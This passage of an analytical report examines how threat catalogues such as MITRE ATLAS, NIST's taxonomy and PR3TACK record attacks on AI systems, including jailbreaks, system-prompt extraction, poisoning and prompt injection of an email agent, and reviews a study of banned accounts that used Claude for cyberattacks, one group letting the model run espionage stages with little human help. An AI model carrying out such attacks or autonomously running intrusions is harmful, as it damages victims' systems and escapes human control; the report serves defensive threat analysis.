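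*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that the dispute matters less than it seems. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. Trying more candidates per step strengthened the attack only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the important places. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients could choose candidates at random and otherwise do the same.

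Suppose an attacker could change a file in 1,000 places, and 20 of those changes would help. With a gradient, he can identify those 20 immediately. If he picks places at random, he needs 149 tries for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Those tries take almost no effort on his own copy of the model, but on somebody else's service they leave 149 queries in the logs.

The ATLAS ratings broadly support Apruzzese's side, since editing an input by hand is rated "realized" and the mathematical methods only "demonstrated". The ratings are less clear for language models. MITRE gives jailbreaks a single rating of "realized", which covers both handwritten and program-optimised prompts, so it doesn't show which kind real attackers used.

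A defender doesn't have to settle the dispute. The malware company should begin by testing crude changes, such as extra text at the end of a file, because real attackers are known to make simple edits. It can still use gradients in its tests, since they find weaknesses faster than trial and error.

### Attacks that ATLAS was said to lack

In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues listed five attacks they could not find in ATLAS. The July 2026 ATLAS file at least partly covers most of them, usually under another name.

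| Attack | What it means | What the July 2026 file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Learning a fact about the whole training set | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) includes "global characteristics of the data" |
| Attribute inference | Filling in a missing detail of one person's record | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) includes reconstructing "sensitive features", which is close |
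| Adversarial fine-tuning | Training a model further to remove its safeguards | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) includes it |
| Prompt stealing | Working out somebody's prompt, typically from the model's output | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) covers getting a model to reveal its instructions, or finding them in a settings file |
| Rowhammer | Flipping bits in a computer's memory by accessing nearby memory over and over | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers direct changes to a model's parameters, but doesn't mention this way of making them |

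MITRE has edited all these records since the survey came out, so the survey may have been right at the time. Either way, someone who searches the file for "property inference" or "adversarial fine-tuning" could easily conclude that it doesn't cover them. A red team that used ATLAS as its only checklist might then skip them. Listing alternative names in each record would fix most of this.

The NIST taxonomy lists some attacks more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues found model poisoning under three separate numbers, and they say that indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks in terms of different goals. An analyst who counts NIST's entries will therefore overestimate how many kinds of attack there are. Kiribuchi and colleagues also found no NIST entry for adversarial fine-tuning, or for malicious code inside a model file, which ATLAS does cover.

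The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made a similar claim about agents in a March 2026 draft, which says that ATLAS lacks tactics for command and control and for lateral movement. MITRE had already created both, Command and Control on 11 April 2024 and Lateral Movement on 27 October 2025. One command and control technique is AI Service API, in which an attacker hides commands in the normal traffic of an AI service. MITRE rates it as realized and cites a Microsoft report on a backdoor that used an OpenAI service this way. The Alliance may have worked from an old copy, which is easy to do because the catalogue changes every month.

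A more convincing gap concerns attackers who let an agent run the whole attack. ATLAS has a technique called Deploy AI Agent, which MITRE added in January 2026 and rates as realized. Its description covers an agent that the attacker launches inside the victim's environment, but not one that runs on the attacker's own computer and breaks into other people's systems.

### Cataloguing attacks before anyone uses them

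ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, so a defender who relies on it is always slightly behind. To help defenders get ahead, Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built PR3TACK (Preemptive Tactics and Countermeasures Knowledgebase), which catalogues plausible techniques that nobody has yet seen in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them*.

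PR3TACK assigns each entry a priority based on the strength of the evidence for it. High means that working code exists, medium means that there is a technical argument that still needs testing, and low means that there are early signs from research. ATLAS already includes some techniques without real victims, so the two catalogues overlap.

| Evidence for a technique | ATT&CK | ATLAS | PR3TACK |
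|---|---|---|---|
| Real attackers have used it | Included | Realized | Outside its purpose |
| A red team has used it on a realistic system | Not enough | Demonstrated | High priority |
| Researchers have working code | Not enough | Feasible | High priority |
| Somebody has a sound technical argument | Not enough | Not enough | Medium priority |

The early release has 17 tactics, including familiar names such as Persistence and new ones such as Governance Subversion, which covers the manipulation of purchasing, policy and standards. In one Governance Subversion technique, an attacker becomes a trusted supplier long before he needs the access. Cognitive Manipulation covers attempts to wear down security analysts with false alarms. ATLAS has a similar technique, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, which MITRE rates as feasible.

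PR3TACK's materials justify the project by citing attacks that did harm but never got into ATT&CK, including a ransomware tactic of shutting down all of a victim's virtual machines. This is a fair criticism of ATT&CK, but because those attacks had already happened, they support recording incidents faster and don't show that anyone can predict new attacks.

If PR3TACK predicted 200 techniques and attackers adopted ten of them within three years, a defender who had prepared for all 200 would have wasted 95 per cent of the effort. The preparation might still be worthwhile if those ten would otherwise have caused enormous damage. PR3TACK is only at version 0.1, so nobody can calculate its success rate yet. Its entries would be easier to test later if each one included a date and an estimate of how likely the attack was.

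### Does the number of techniques measure an attacker?

Analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled and well-funded group. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tested this assumption on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covers the use of Claude to attack ordinary computer systems and contains no figures on evasion, extraction or poisoning.

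The team matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK and found 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Writing malware was the most common use of Claude, by 560 accounts, while only 54 used it for lateral movement. The least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, reprinted by IT-Online. That difference is too small to tell a beginner from an expert by counting techniques.

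Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27, so the number accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk. Their clearest example is a group they call GTG-1002, which ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It was unusual because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next with little human help.

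The study counts only what people asked Claude to do, and a skilled attacker may do most of the work without Claude. Someone who asked for help with three techniques could have used 40. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught and had enough detail about, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented.

The risk score is also Anthropic's own. Guru and colleagues report that accounts that carried out lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But they also say that their scoring gives such activities the most weight, which may explain part of the difference. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

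The figures of 16 and 20 don't describe people who attack AI systems, but counting techniques has the same weakness there, as examples from ATLAS show. The stranger who attacked the clinic's email agent used five techniques by writing one message. Carlini and colleagues needed new mathematics to recover the last layer of a commercial language model, but ATLAS would record little more than one technique, Extract AI Model, so a count would rank them below the stranger.

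Counts also depend on how finely a catalogue divides techniques. MITRE split AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques in July 2026, so the same attack using all three would have counted as one in June and three in August. Better measures are what the attacker achieved, how many victims he reached and how much of the work was automated, though these are harder to find out.

Guru and colleagues also think ATT&CK leaves out automation. Every action they observed fitted an existing category, but no category covered an agent that chooses its own targets or runs a whole attack. They want MITRE to add categories that apply across techniques, and Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE. They used version 18 of ATT&CK. The two versions since have added AI techniques and a record of an AI-orchestrated campaign, which may have filled part of the gap.

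### Does publishing TTPs help attackers?

Attackers can read the catalogues too, and the best evidence that publication helps them comes from ATLAS itself. MITRE rates Adversarial AI Attack Implementations, the technique of obtaining code that other people have written, as realized, and warns that criminals can turn researchers' software libraries into weapons. In its record for LLM Jailbreak, MITRE says that people often publish prompts known to work, which anyone can copy without understanding why they work.

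The rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the technique also covers tools that weren't designed for attacking AI. The fraudsters in Shanghai, for example, used software that animates photographs. Still, MITRE gives lower ratings to reading about attacks. It rates searching journals and technical blogs as only feasible, and searching online collections of unreviewed papers as demonstrated. If these ratings are roughly right, working code helps attackers more than descriptions like those in a catalogue of TTPs.

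Defenders have also used published research. Cylance released a patch three days after two researchers published their bypass, and Vassilev and colleagues say that no criminal attacks followed. OpenAI and Google changed their services because of Carlini and colleagues' work on extracting a model's last layer. The publishers of six image datasets added hashes after researchers warned them about poisoning.

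In the last two cases, however, the researchers warned the companies or publishers directly, so those cases are better evidence for warning the defender than for disclosing the method publicly. Cylance's customers were exposed for three days to a method anyone could read about, and they may have been lucky.

Publishing attacks on AI is riskier than publishing ordinary software flaws, which the manufacturer can usually patch. No comparable fix exists for evasion or prompt injection, so a published method may stay useful to attackers for years.

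On the other hand, secrecy wouldn't protect defenders for long against a method as simple as writing instructions in an email, because attackers can discover it by themselves. Meanwhile, a hospital that has never heard of the method won't think to restrict its agent. The balance seems to favour publishing a technique's name, how it works and what to do about it, but not working code, at least until the target's developer has had time to respond. PR3TACK encourages contributors to submit such code for attacks that nobody has used yet, which is where publication could do the most harm. This assessment rests on a handful of cases. A proper test would compare how often criminals used a technique before and after its publication, and nobody has the data to do that.

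### What threat intelligence for AI systems still lacks

Analysts who track ordinary malware exchange hashes of malicious files and the addresses of servers that attackers use. Neither works well for attacks on AI. Changing one parameter of a poisoned model gives the file a new hash, and an attacker can reword an injected prompt in seconds. Reports of attacks on AI need to describe behaviour instead, such as an agent reading invoices it wasn't asked to read and then emailing them to a stranger.

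Incident reports also need to include the number of failed attempts. Suppose two clinics each report one successful prompt injection, but one received ten malicious messages and the other received 10,000. The success rates are 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, so the second clinic's defences are more worth copying. A catalogue that records only successes would make the two look the same. Reports should also include the agent's permissions and the model's version, since an attack that worked on one version may fail on the next.

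Even the most detailed public studies omit totals. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, but they don't give the full number. Readers can't tell whether the sample is half of the total or one in a hundred, and they can't check the underlying conversations. Other AI companies would have to publish comparable figures before anyone could say whether attackers prefer one company's models or one company is better at catching them.

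Anthropic also shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. This informs large organisations quickly, but a small clinic that uses an email agent probably isn't one of those partners. It has to wait for a public report or a new ATLAS entry, and neither can appear until a victim notices the attack and chooses to report it.
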